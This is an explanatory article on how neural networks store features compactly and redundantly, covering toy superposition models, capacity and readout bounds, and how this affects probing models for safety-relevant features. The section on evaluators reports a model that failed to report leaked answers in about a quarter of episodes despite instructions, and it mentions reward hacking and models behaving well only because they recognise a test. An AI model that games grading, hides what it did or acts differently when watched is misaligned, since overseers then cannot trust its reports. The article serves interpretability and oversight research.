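# Compressed and redundant representations in neural networks, and the recovery of safety-relevant features

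## What does it mean to store information compactly or redundantly?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. The lists between layers carry information about the input, such as its language, subject and tone. Networks seem to store more properties of the input in a list than the list has entries, which is a form of compression. They also tend to store the same property in several places, which is redundancy. Both matter to anyone who examines these numbers to find out, for example, whether a model's answer is an attempt to deceive.

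### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a set of neurons working in parallel, and the list of their outputs is the layer's activation vector. The length of that list, $m$, is the layer's width. A language model produces one such vector at every layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word). The vector can be pictured as an arrow in a space with $m$ axes, one per neuron, which is why researchers describe representations in terms of directions, angles and overlap.

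Today's large language models are transformers. The layers of a transformer pass information to each other through the residual stream, a running sum of vectors that every layer reads from and adds to. Because layers add to the sum instead of replacing it, later layers can still use what early ones contributed, as the background section of *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) explains.

The individual entries of such a vector do not always mean much. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the word "neuron" only for axes that the architecture makes special, typically by applying a ReLU to each entry separately. A word embedding, the vector that a model assigns to a word before any further processing, has no such axes. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix and undoing the multiplication in the next set of weights gives an identical model with completely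 different entries. Roughly the same is true of the residual stream. Researchers who study these vectors therefore have to look for interesting directions.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains a dog". The word is hard to define precisely, and Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions without committing firmly to any of them.

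The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a network writes each feature along its own direction in activation space. If there are $d$ features with values $f_1, \dots, f_d$ and directions $w_1, \dots, w_d$, the activation vector is approximately

$$h \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d.$$

The hypothesis requires only that the network represent the answer linearly. Working out that answer, such as whether a text is sarcastic, may take many layers of nonlinear computation.

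The standard example of a feature direction comes from word embeddings. Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Adding the difference "woman" minus "man" to "king" therefore gives a vector near "queen", and that difference is a feature direction for gender. To read the feature from a new vector, one projects the vector onto this direction by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products.

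Anthropic has applied the same idea to a frontier model. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes using probes, which are small classifiers trained on labelled activations, to detect emotions. Anthropic computed the probe for each emotion from residual stream activations recorded on synthetic stories whose characters feel that emotion, then applied it to the model's own conversations. Anthropic cautions that these probes pick up an emotion belonging to any character in the text, including the user or a fictional person. A high reading for sadness may therefore have nothing to do with the assistant, even if the probe has found a real direction for sadness in the activations.

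*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some of them that way. The strong version has known counterexamples. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, the days of the week lie on a circle, which no single direction can capture. Counterexamples can't refute the weak version, because a defender can always reply that the failed case is not one of the features it covers. Results for word arithmetic also vary with the test. GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. The survey concludes that a claim of linearity makes sense only for a named model, a place in that model, a feature and a set of inputs. That seems right, and it is stricter than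 common practice, since most of the papers the survey catalogues assume the hypothesis to justify a method.

### Mixed neurons, overlapping directions and spare copies

Most neurons don't stand for a single feature. A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated properties. Some neurons in vision models, for example, respond to both poetry and dice. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 describe the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Short descriptions accounted for more than half of a neuron's variation in only 5,203 cases, under 2% of the total.

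Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and people often take it for proof that the network has run out of room. A two-neuron example shows why it isn't. Let feature 1 be "in French" and feature 2 "mentions a dog", and give each its own neuron, so that their directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, to about $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The two neurons then hold

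$$0.71\,(f_1 - f_2) \quad \text{and} \quad 0.71\,(f_1 + f_2).$$

Each neuron now responds to both French and dogs, so an observer who examined the neurons one at a time would call both polysemantic. The two feature directions no longer line up with individual neurons, but their dot product is still zero. Projecting the activation vector onto the first direction therefore returns exactly $f_1$, and projecting it onto the second returns exactly $f_2$, so no information is lost.

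Training can produce this arrangement. The essay describes a network with four ReLU neurons that learned to multiply two numbers, $x$ and $y$. A natural way to do this uses the identity $xy = \tfrac14(x+y)^2 - \tfrac14(x-y)^2$, so the neurons respond to the sum and the difference of the inputs. Those are the original axes turned by 45 degrees. Somebody testing one neuron with $x$ and then with $y$ would find that it responds to both, even though the network has only two quantities to represent.

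Superposition is a property of the directions that represent features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it by two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature (have a nonzero dot product with it), and a single readout must still be able to recover every feature's value to a stated accuracy. A readout is any procedure, linear or not, that estimates feature values from an activation vector. Elhage and colleagues describe superposition more simply as having more features than dimensions. The two definitions typically agree, because a space with $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, and any further direction must overlap with some of the others.

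Suppose two features are stored along directions of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart, so their dot product is 0.5. If the second feature is fully active and the first is absent, projecting onto the first direction returns 0.5 instead of 0. This error is called interference. Whether a network can tolerate it depends largely on how many features are active at once, and researchers have studied this mainly in small "toy" networks. The essay's author thinks superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity seen in practice, and admits to having no concrete example of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model.

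Information is stored redundantly when several neurons, directions or layers each hold a copy, so that losing one copy changes little. In the simplest case, two neurons both hold $f_1$. If an experimenter ablates only one of them (removes or replaces its activity), any later layer that can read the other works as before. The experimenter might then wrongly conclude that the ablated neuron had nothing to do with the feature.

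A single layer can store information both compactly and redundantly. If a feature's direction is spread evenly over 1,000 neurons, deleting one neuron lowers the projected value by only 0.1%, so the feature is stored redundantly across neurons. The layer may also compress hundreds of other features into directions that overlap with this one, which is called superposition. Someone examining the layer one neuron at a time would not see either property clearly.

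### What an evaluator wants from the inside of a model

Someone evaluating a model before release would like to read certain internal variables directly, such as intent to deceive, an undisclosed goal, or evaluation awareness (a representation, stated or unstated, that the model is being tested). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports probes for dishonesty, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task) and evaluation awareness. Anthropic ran these probes on every transcript during most of the later stages of training. Outputs alone are a weak substitute, since a model that recognises a test can behave well because it is being tested. Models also don't reliably volunteer what they have done. In one of Anthropic's honesty tests, which let answers leak into the working environment, Mythos 5 failed to report the leak in around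 25% of the episodes in which it saw one, even with instructions to report it. Claude models nearly always admitted using such material when asked afterwards.

Evaluators can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but the same system card notes that evaluation awareness does not always appear there. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write. It calls both measures imperfect, but concludes from them that more intelligent systems will be harder to monitor through their reasoning text. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also report, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make oversight work are weakening, some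 faster than they had expected. These findings explain why evaluators want to read activations, although they don't make activations trustworthy by default.

### A ladder of claims

"The model represents that it is being tested" can mean several things, and they need different evidence. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. In plain words, with an example for each:

1. *Encoded.* Some readout of the activation vector predicts the feature better than a guess made without the vector. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on move records of the board game Othello, and linear probes asked whether a stone was black or white scored 62–75%; that shows encoding only if a guess from, say, the commoner colour on each square scores lower.
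2. *Readable.* A stated kind of readout recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues asked the same OthelloGPT probes in 2023 whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%.
3. *Identified as a direction.* The method finds the feature's own direction, apart from its sign and scale. If French texts in a sample always mention dogs and no others do, either direction in the rotated example reads "French" perfectly, so a perfect score cannot tell the experimenter which one is the French direction.
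4. *Preserved in a substitute model.* Replacing the activation vector with a reconstruction leaves the network's behaviour intact. Researchers test this by feeding later layers the output of a sparse autoencoder, a model that rebuilds activation vectors from a few learned directions, and checking whether next-word prediction suffers.
5. *Causally used.* Changing the feature changes behaviour along the route that the claim describes. Anthropic found that steering Mythos Preview with its emotion vectors (adding them to the activations during a run) could shift the model's preferences and behaviour in the direction of the emotion.
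6. *Part of a tested explanation.* An account built from features predicts the results of interventions that nobody used in building it. If OthelloGPT picks legal moves by consulting an internal board, the account should predict how its moves change when an experimenter flips one stone on that board in a fresh position.

Linear probes recovered the board state from OthelloGPT more accurately when they classified stones as "mine or yours" instead of by colour. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so "mine or yours" is the natural way to describe a stone. Working out its colour requires combining that label with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do. The poor scores for colour could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the network kept no linear record of the board.

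The ladder image is slightly misleading because a higher rung does not always include the lower ones. Shi and colleagues point out that a later layer may use a feature without recovering its value as accurately as "readable" requires. A substitute can also preserve behaviour while computing it differently. Lee and colleagues draw the most important distinction, which is between forming a representation and using it. A probe can show that a feature has become readable at some layer, but not, by itself, that anything downstream depends on it.

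*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the finding in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that 43% of transcripts from its automated behavioural audit scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 means that internal readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model makes, which sounds like the fifth rung. But the score is a judge's assessment, made after an investigator has reviewed the transcript with interpretability tools. That is weaker evidence of a connection than suppressing the awareness and watching whether the choice changes. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the effect of evaluation awareness.

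## How can a layer represent more features than it has dimensions?

A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if few features are active at once and the readout can discard small errors. The smallest example has two features and one dimension.

### Two features in one dimension

Suppose each feature is either active (value 1) or inactive (value 0), and each is active with probability $p$, independently of the other. The layer has width 1, so its activation vector is a single number. Let the first feature add 1 to that number and the second subtract 1:

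$$h = f_1 - f_2.$$

A ReLU readout estimates the first feature as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$.

| Active features | $h$ | Estimate of $f_1$ | Estimate of $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |

The readout errs only when both features are active, which happens with probability $p^2$. A common score for a readout is $R^2$, the share of a feature's variance that the readout explains. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Here the mean squared error on each feature is $p^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so

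$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At $p = 0.05$ this is about 0.95, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear readout does much worse. It can only scale $h$ and add a constant, so its best possible $R^2$ is the squared correlation between $f_1$ and $h$. Half the variance of $h$ comes from the other feature, so this maximum is exactly 0.5 for every $p$. The best linear estimate of $f_1$ is $p + h/2$. At $p = 0.05$, it gives 0.55 when only the first feature is active and −0.45 when only the second is. The ReLU succeeds because it sets such negative values to zero.

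The alternative is to give the whole dimension to one feature and drop the other. Shi and colleagues compare the total squared errors. Always reading the dropped feature as 0 gives an error of $p$, while sharing gives $2p^2$, so sharing has the lower error whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.05$, the errors are 0.05 and 0.005. Shi and colleagues add that guessing the dropped feature's average instead of 0 would lower the error from dropping it to $p(1-p)$. Sharing with the ReLU readout then has the lower error only when $p$ is below one third.

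### Three directions in a plane

Three features fit in a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is $-\tfrac12$. If only the first feature is active, with value $t > 0$, projecting the activation vector onto the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU sets both negative numbers to zero, leaving the correct feature values $t$, $0$ and $0$. The same method works when only the second or only the third feature is active.

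But the three directions add up to zero. If all three features are equally active, their contributions cancel and the layer holds the same vector as when none is active, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. Red, green and blue are each assigned one of the three directions, and a colour's vector is the sum of these directions, weighted by the amount of each primary. Equal amounts of the three primaries cancel, so white has the same vector as black. A dark red, with amounts $(\tfrac13, 0, 0)$, has the same vector as a salmon pink, with amounts $(1, \tfrac23, \tfrac23)$, because the pink is the dark red plus two thirds of each primary. If every colour uses at most two of the three primaries, no two colours share a vector.

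Even then, the simple ReLU readout can get the amounts wrong. With red and green both at 1, the three projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the readout gives the right primaries at half their strength. With red at 1 and green at 0.4, green's projection is −0.1, so the readout gives 0 for green. The vector still determines both amounts, so a better readout could recover them.

### What training finds

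Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to see whether training would find such arrangements unaided. Its inputs are the feature values themselves. Each feature is active with probability $p$, and an active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$, whose columns are the feature directions, compresses the $d$ values into $m$ numbers, and the same matrix transposed reads them back:

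$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Training adjusts $W$ and the bias $b$ to make the following loss small on average:

$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2.$$

The importance $I_i$ sets how heavily the loss weights errors on feature $i$. The loss has no term for overlap, so any overlap between directions arises because it helps reconstruction.

The experiments varied how rare and how important the features were. In one of them, Elhage and colleagues trained the model to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions:

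- With every feature active all the time, the two most important features got perpendicular directions of their own, and the model dropped the other three.
- With each feature inactive 80% of the time, the model stored four features as two antipodal pairs (pairs of opposite directions, as in the first example) and dropped the least important.
- At 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon.

A version without the ReLU stored only the $m$ most important features, however rare they were. To explain the difference, Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of active features. When features are rare, the inputs that matter most have one active feature or none. With one active feature, the ReLU removes all negative interference without increasing the loss, and a small negative bias can remove weak positive interference too. In a linear model, both kinds of interference count as errors, and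 storing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the loss. The negative bias also shrinks active features, but the trained models had longer feature directions, which offset this.

They also mapped the simplest case, two features in one dimension, varying the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first and $p$ from 1 down to 0.01. The second feature was either dropped, stored with the first as an antipodal pair, or given the whole dimension. The best arrangement changed abruptly as importance and sparsity varied. They calculated the loss for each arrangement and found that the losses cross, so the optimum switches at the crossing. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with the paper, solved the case without a bias exactly and found another possibility. When both features are common and important, the best weights can be about 0.71 for each,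 with the same sign, so the neuron stores something close to their sum.

With 400 equally important features and a width of 30, the number of features the model stored rose unevenly as they became rarer. The model stayed near one dimension per feature, and then near half a dimension per feature, over wide ranges of sparsity. Features in antipodal pairs use half a dimension each. Features also formed triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms (cubes with one face twisted by 45 degrees). These groups often occupied perpendicular subspaces, so features in one group did not interfere with those in another.

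Elhage and colleagues related the shapes to the Thomson problem, the problem of how repelling charges spread out over a sphere. They also thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and might partly be a quirk of the toy model. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, which confirms that the effect is real in this model but provides little evidence about larger networks.

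### The least possible overlap

Some overlap is unavoidable once $d$ exceeds $m$. For $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions,

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}.$$

The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. The proof of the bound uses the $d \times d$ matrix of all the dot products, $W^\top W$. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $d$. At most $m$ of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in an $m$-dimensional space. The sum of the matrix's squared entries equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when $m$ eigenvalues equal $d/m$ and the rest are zero. The minimum is therefore $d^2/m$, and subtracting the diagonal's contribution of $d$ gives the lower bound, $d(d-m)/m$.

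For five directions in a plane, the bound is $5 \times 3 / 2 = 7.5$. In a regular pentagon, each direction has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two at 144 degrees. The squared dot products are about 0.095 and 0.655, so each direction contributes $2 \times (0.095 + 0.655) = 1.5$. The five directions total 7.5, which equals the bound. The antipodal pair and the triangle also meet their own bounds, which are 2 and 1.5. Arrangements that reach the minimum are tight frames, which means that $WW^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and all directions in the space get equal weight.

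A related result, the Welch bound, limits how small the largest single overlap can be:

$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}.$$

For a million features in 10,000 dimensions, this overlap is only about 0.01. Suppose every overlap were that small and 100 other features were active at strength 1. If the overlaps had random signs, the errors would mostly cancel, leaving a total error of about 0.1. If they all had the same sign, the errors would add up to 1, as large as the signal.

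Ivanitskiy and colleagues study the same ReLU readout and ask only whether it identifies which features are active. One of their examples stores 50 features in 25 dimensions, with every pair of directions overlapping by $+\tfrac17$ or $-\tfrac17$. If three features are active at value 1, an inactive feature has a projection of at most $\tfrac37$, while an active one has at least $1 - \tfrac27 = \tfrac57$. A bias of $-\tfrac37$ therefore makes the output zero for every inactive feature and positive for every active one. With four active features, both bounds equal $\tfrac47$, and they prove that three is the most active features the readout can always identify. Larger sets can still work if the signs are favourable, and they show a set of six that the readout identifies correctly.

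### Capacity, or fractions of a dimension

The overlap bound describes a whole set of directions. To see how much room a single feature gets, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define its capacity as

$$C_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_j \cdot w_i)^2},$$

where $\|w_i\|$ is the length of the feature's direction and the sum includes $j = i$. A feature perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1. A dropped feature, whose direction has length zero, has capacity 0 by convention. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name "dimensionality". For directions of length 1 the numerator is 1, and the values are easy to check.

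| Arrangement | Features and dimensions | Squared overlaps with the others | Capacity of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 in 1 | 1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 in 2 | 1/4 + 1/4 | 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 | 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 | 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 in 2 | 1.5 | 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 in 3 | 5/3 in total | 1/(1 + 5/3) = 3/8 |

In each row, the capacity equals the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that this holds for every tight frame of unit-length directions. It also points out that capacity doesn't determine the shape, since a cube would have the same capacity, 3/8, as the antiprism that the toy models learned.

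Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities of the features in a layer add up to at most the layer's width. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $C_i$ is also the squared correlation between a feature and the projection onto its own direction. This is why the antipodal pair's capacity of 1/2 matches the ceiling of 0.5 for linear readouts in the first example. The ReLU readout scored 0.95 on the same arrangement at $p = 0.05$, so a feature with low capacity may still be easy to recover.

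### Which features share

A layer has a fixed amount of capacity, and each unit should go to the feature where it reduces the loss most. If each additional unit given to a feature reduces the loss by less than the one before, the best allocation spreads capacity over several features, which then share dimensions. If the reductions grow instead, the best allocation gives some features a full dimension and others nothing.

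To work out which case applies, Scherlis and colleagues chose a task with a solvable loss. The target is $y = \sum_i v_i f_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The network has $m$ neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the features, and it outputs their total plus a bias. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best choice of bias, the expected squared error is

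$$(\kappa - 1)\sum_i \left(\|w_i\|^2 - v_i\right)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the fourth moment, the average of $f_i^4$. It is large when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. The first sum is the error from giving features the wrong weight, which includes dropping them. The second is interference, which comes from products such as $f_1 f_2$ that appear in the network's output but not in the target. A large $\kappa$ increases the error from dropping a feature relative to the error from letting it overlap with others.

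The threshold is $\kappa = 3$, the value for a normal distribution. At or below it, the $m$ most important features get a dimension each and the rest get nothing. Above it, features share dimensions if their importance lies in the range

$$\frac{2\lambda}{\kappa - 1} < v_i < \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is whatever number makes the capacities add up to $m$. More important features get a full dimension, and less important ones get none. Sparsity enters through $\kappa$. If a feature is active with probability $p$ and its active values are spread uniformly around zero, then $\kappa = 9/(5p)$, which exceeds 3 once $p$ falls below 0.6. At $p = 0.05$, $\kappa$ is 36 and the sharing range runs from about $0.06\lambda$ to $\lambda$, so features of very unequal importance can share.

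The exact threshold and the geometry both depend on this loss. In the quadratic model, all the sharing features form one large group, and capacity changes smoothly with importance, whereas the model of Elhage and colleagues has a wide region where capacity stays near 1/2. The neat polygons therefore seem to result from one particular objective. In both models, sparsity encourages sharing, and a sufficiently unimportant feature gets dropped.

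### When features occur together

The examples so far assume that features are active independently, which is rarely true of real text. "Christmas", for example, appears more often near "December" than near "July". When Elhage and colleagues correlated the features in their toy model, the model tended to store them in perpendicular directions. With less room, it stored them in nearby directions, and with less still, it merged them into one direction. It tended to store features that rarely occurred together in opposite directions, where a ReLU can remove the interference.

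When correlated features are stored in similar directions, the interference between them can help recover their values. Suppose two features always have the same value $f$, and one dimension stores both with weight 0.71. The projection for the first feature is then $0.5f$ from the feature itself plus $0.5f$ from the other one, which gives $f$ without any ReLU. But if the correlation fails and only the first feature is active, with value 1, both read as 0.5.

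Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call this constructive interference and show that it arises with real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each short stretch of Wikipedia text, then trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues to compress those records. In a model of width 1,000, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to appear together. Although the month directions all overlapped, a linear readout recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98. "December" added to the reading for "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancelled.

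The number of available dimensions also affects how a model arranges its features. In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues gave the model twelve artificial features whose correlations ran in a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the model arranged them in a circle, and with six to ten it used antipodal pairs. With twelve, it made all the feature directions perpendicular. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours constructive interference. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires a direction of length about 1 for every feature, so the squared weights add up to about $d$. A solution that relies on correlations needs a total of only about $m$.

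A model can use both methods, even for a single word. The model gave "Beatles" little capacity of its own because the word was rare in the text. When "Beatles" was the only active word, the model barely reconstructed it, with an $R^2$ near zero. On held-out text, where related words such as the band members' surnames often appeared nearby, its $R^2$ was above 0.5. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the samples containing the word. When the context appeared without the word, the ReLU and negative bias suppressed false positives. A high reading for "Beatles" is therefore partly evidence about the surrounding words. Prieto and colleagues do not yet have a general rule for when each method dominates.

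Features can form a circle for reasons other than correlation. Networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) arrange numbers in circles even when each pair of numbers appears only once in the data. Prieto and colleagues argue that such a network stores sines and cosines because it computes with them, and that plotting those values produces a circle whether or not the network uses superposition. In one of these networks, accuracy fell from 100% to 94% when they kept only the sine and cosine directions, and to 3% when they removed only those directions.

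## How much of the stored information can be read back?

The amount that can be read back depends on the readout. When one number stored two features, each active 5% of the time, a ReLU recovered about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear map recovered only half. For wider layers, the theory concerns how wide a layer must be for a particular kind of readout to work, given $d$ features of which at most $k$ are active at once. The running example has a million features ($d = 10^6$), with up to 20 active at once ($k = 20$).

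### One fixed linear map

A linear readout has a probe direction $v_i$ for each feature and estimates the feature's value as $v_i \cdot h$. A linear probe does this, and so does a neuron in the next layer before it applies its nonlinearity. Since $h$ is a sum of feature directions, the estimate splits into two parts:

$$v_i \cdot h = (v_i \cdot w_i)\,f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot w_j)\,f_j.$$

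The first part should equal $f_i$, and the sum is interference.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, set a demanding standard for this readout. Every estimate must lie within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, for every combination of at most $k$ active features with values between −1 and 1. They let the designer choose both the feature directions and the probe directions, and prove that the smallest sufficient width lies between

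$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{d}{k} \quad\text{and}\quad k^2 \log d,$$

up to constant factors that depend on $\varepsilon$.

The upper bound comes from random directions. Each direction has entries of $\pm 1/\sqrt m$ with random signs, and the same directions serve as probes. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features can add at most $\varepsilon$ of interference. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than $\mu$ is at most $2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$, and there are about $d^2/2$ pairs, so a width of about $4 \log d/\mu^2$ is enough. Setting $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ gives $4k^2 \log d/\varepsilon^2$. Doubling $k$ halves the permitted overlap, which requires four times the width. The required width grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so for fixed $k$ and $\varepsilon$ a layer can hold exponentially many features in its width.

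Showing that crowded feature directions must overlap isn't enough to prove the lower bound, because overlapping features can sometimes still be read separately. Suppose two features have directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$. These overlap a lot, but the probe $(1, -1)$ returns exactly $f_1$ and the probe $(0, 1.41)$ returns $f_2$. A probe must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but it need not resemble its own feature's direction. Garg and colleagues construct a case where all the feature directions nearly coincide and each is almost perpendicular to its own probe. This construction requires long vectors, because if all directions and probes have length close to 1, each probe must roughly match its feature's direction.

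The proof therefore uses the $d \times d$ matrix of products $v_i \cdot w_j$, whose rank is at most $m$. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a matrix with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. In the running example, if $m$ is too small, any group of about 12,000 features therefore contains a pair in which one feature shifts the other's probe reading by more than $\varepsilon/20$. Turán's theorem, a result in graph theory, then implies that such pairs are common enough for some probe to receive this much interference from each of at least 40 features. At least 20 of these shift the reading in the same direction, so activating those 20 together moves it by more than $\varepsilon$ even though the probe's own feature is absent.

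That failure occurs only for unlucky combinations of features. Shi and colleagues caution that average accuracy can behave differently, and a rough calculation suggests by how much. With a permitted error of 0.5, the random construction needs a width of about 88,000 to guarantee that accuracy for every combination of 20 features. For one combination picked without regard to the directions, most of the interference cancels. The same kind of probability bound then gives a width of about 2,300, at which, on average, at most one of the million features would be misread by more than 0.5. This width grows in proportion to $k$, while the width needed for the guarantee grows with $k^2$. The guarantee matters most to someone who worries about rare inputs.

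The lower bound still holds when the readout includes a bias and a ReLU, as Garg and colleagues prove for Boolean features (those that are either 0 or 1). A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so if its output separates the cases where a feature is present from those where it is absent, a threshold on $v_i \cdot h$ would have separated them too. This is consistent with the two-feature example, where the ReLU readout did well on average but failed whenever both features were active, a case that a guarantee for $k = 2$ has to cover. Shi and colleagues say the lower bound does not apply to readouts with a nonlinearity, which is too broad because it does apply to this simple and very common one.

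### Solving for the active features

Compressed sensing is a branch of signal processing that reconstructs signals with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements. One of its standard methods, basis pursuit, finds the set of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all the sets that would produce the observed vector $h$. Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho showed in 2006 that, for suitable feature directions, this method exactly recovers every combination of $k$ active features from a vector of width about $k \log(d/k)$.

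Basis pursuit does better than a linear map because it estimates all the features jointly. Once it has attributed part of the vector to one feature, that part no longer counts as evidence for another. In the colour example, red at 1 and green at 0.4 gave a ReLU readout of 0 for green. The amounts of red, green and blue that produce the same vector are

$$(1 + t,\; 0.4 + t,\; t)$$

for any number $t$. If amounts can't be negative, $t$ is at least 0 and the total is $1.4 + 3t$. The total is smallest at $t = 0$, which gives the right colour. But if negative amounts are possible, $(0.6, 0, -0.4)$ has a total of only 1, and the method picks it instead.

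The recovery guarantee depends on the feature directions as well as on the method. A standard sufficient condition is restricted isometry, meaning that a sum of only a few feature directions has nearly the length it would have if they were perpendicular. Random directions satisfy this with high probability once the layer is wide enough, but a trained network's directions might not. Nobody can check the condition without knowing those directions.

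Basis pursuit also requires solving an optimisation problem for every input, which a single layer cannot generally do. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2010 result by Gregor and LeCun that learning a fast substitute for this optimisation required a specialised recurrent network, even when the directions were known. The paper suggests that the usual sparse autoencoder, whose encoder is nearly linear, is too weak to replace the optimisation. A vector may therefore contain feature values that neither a linear probe nor a standard sparse autoencoder can extract.

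### Patterns that no readout can separate

No readout can distinguish two permitted patterns of feature values that produce the same activation vector, as white and black did in the colour example. When features can take any real value, two patterns with $k$ active features each differ in at most $2k$ places. Keeping all these patterns distinct requires every set of $2k$ feature directions to be linearly independent, so the width must be at least $2k$. A width of exactly $2k$ is enough if the directions are random and the arithmetic is exact. In the running example that width is 40, although a readout might have to search about $4 \times 10^{101}$ possible sets of 20 features.

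Assuming exact arithmetic makes storage look easier than it is, because a single number with unlimited precision could store a million Boolean features in its binary digits. Shi and colleagues point out that width limits the number of distinguishable messages only once the precision is fixed. For example, specifying which 20 of a million features are active takes about 338 bits. If each entry of the activation vector has 256 distinguishable values (8 bits), a layer needs at least 43 entries.

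For a million features and 20 active at once, the formulas give these widths:

| Readout | Formula | Width |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map, necessary | $(k^2/\ln k)\,\ln(d/k)$ | about 1,450 |
| One linear map, sufficient | $k^2 \ln d$ | about 5,500 |
| Linear map with bias and ReLU, Boolean features, necessary | $(k^2/\ln k)\,\ln(d/k)$ | about 1,450 |
| Basis pursuit, sufficient | $k \ln(d/k)$ | about 220 |
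| Any readout, exact arithmetic, real values | $2k$ | 40 |

Every row except the last sets unknown constants to one, so the figures in those rows are only orders of magnitude. For instance, the 5,500 corresponds to the 88,000 that the random construction needed at an error of 0.5. The lower bound for a plain linear map holds only when the permitted error is above 0.2 at these values of $d$ and $k$. The growth rates are more reliable than the figures themselves. Doubling $k$ to 40 multiplies the linear widths by three to four and the basis pursuit width by just under two.

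### When the directions are unknown

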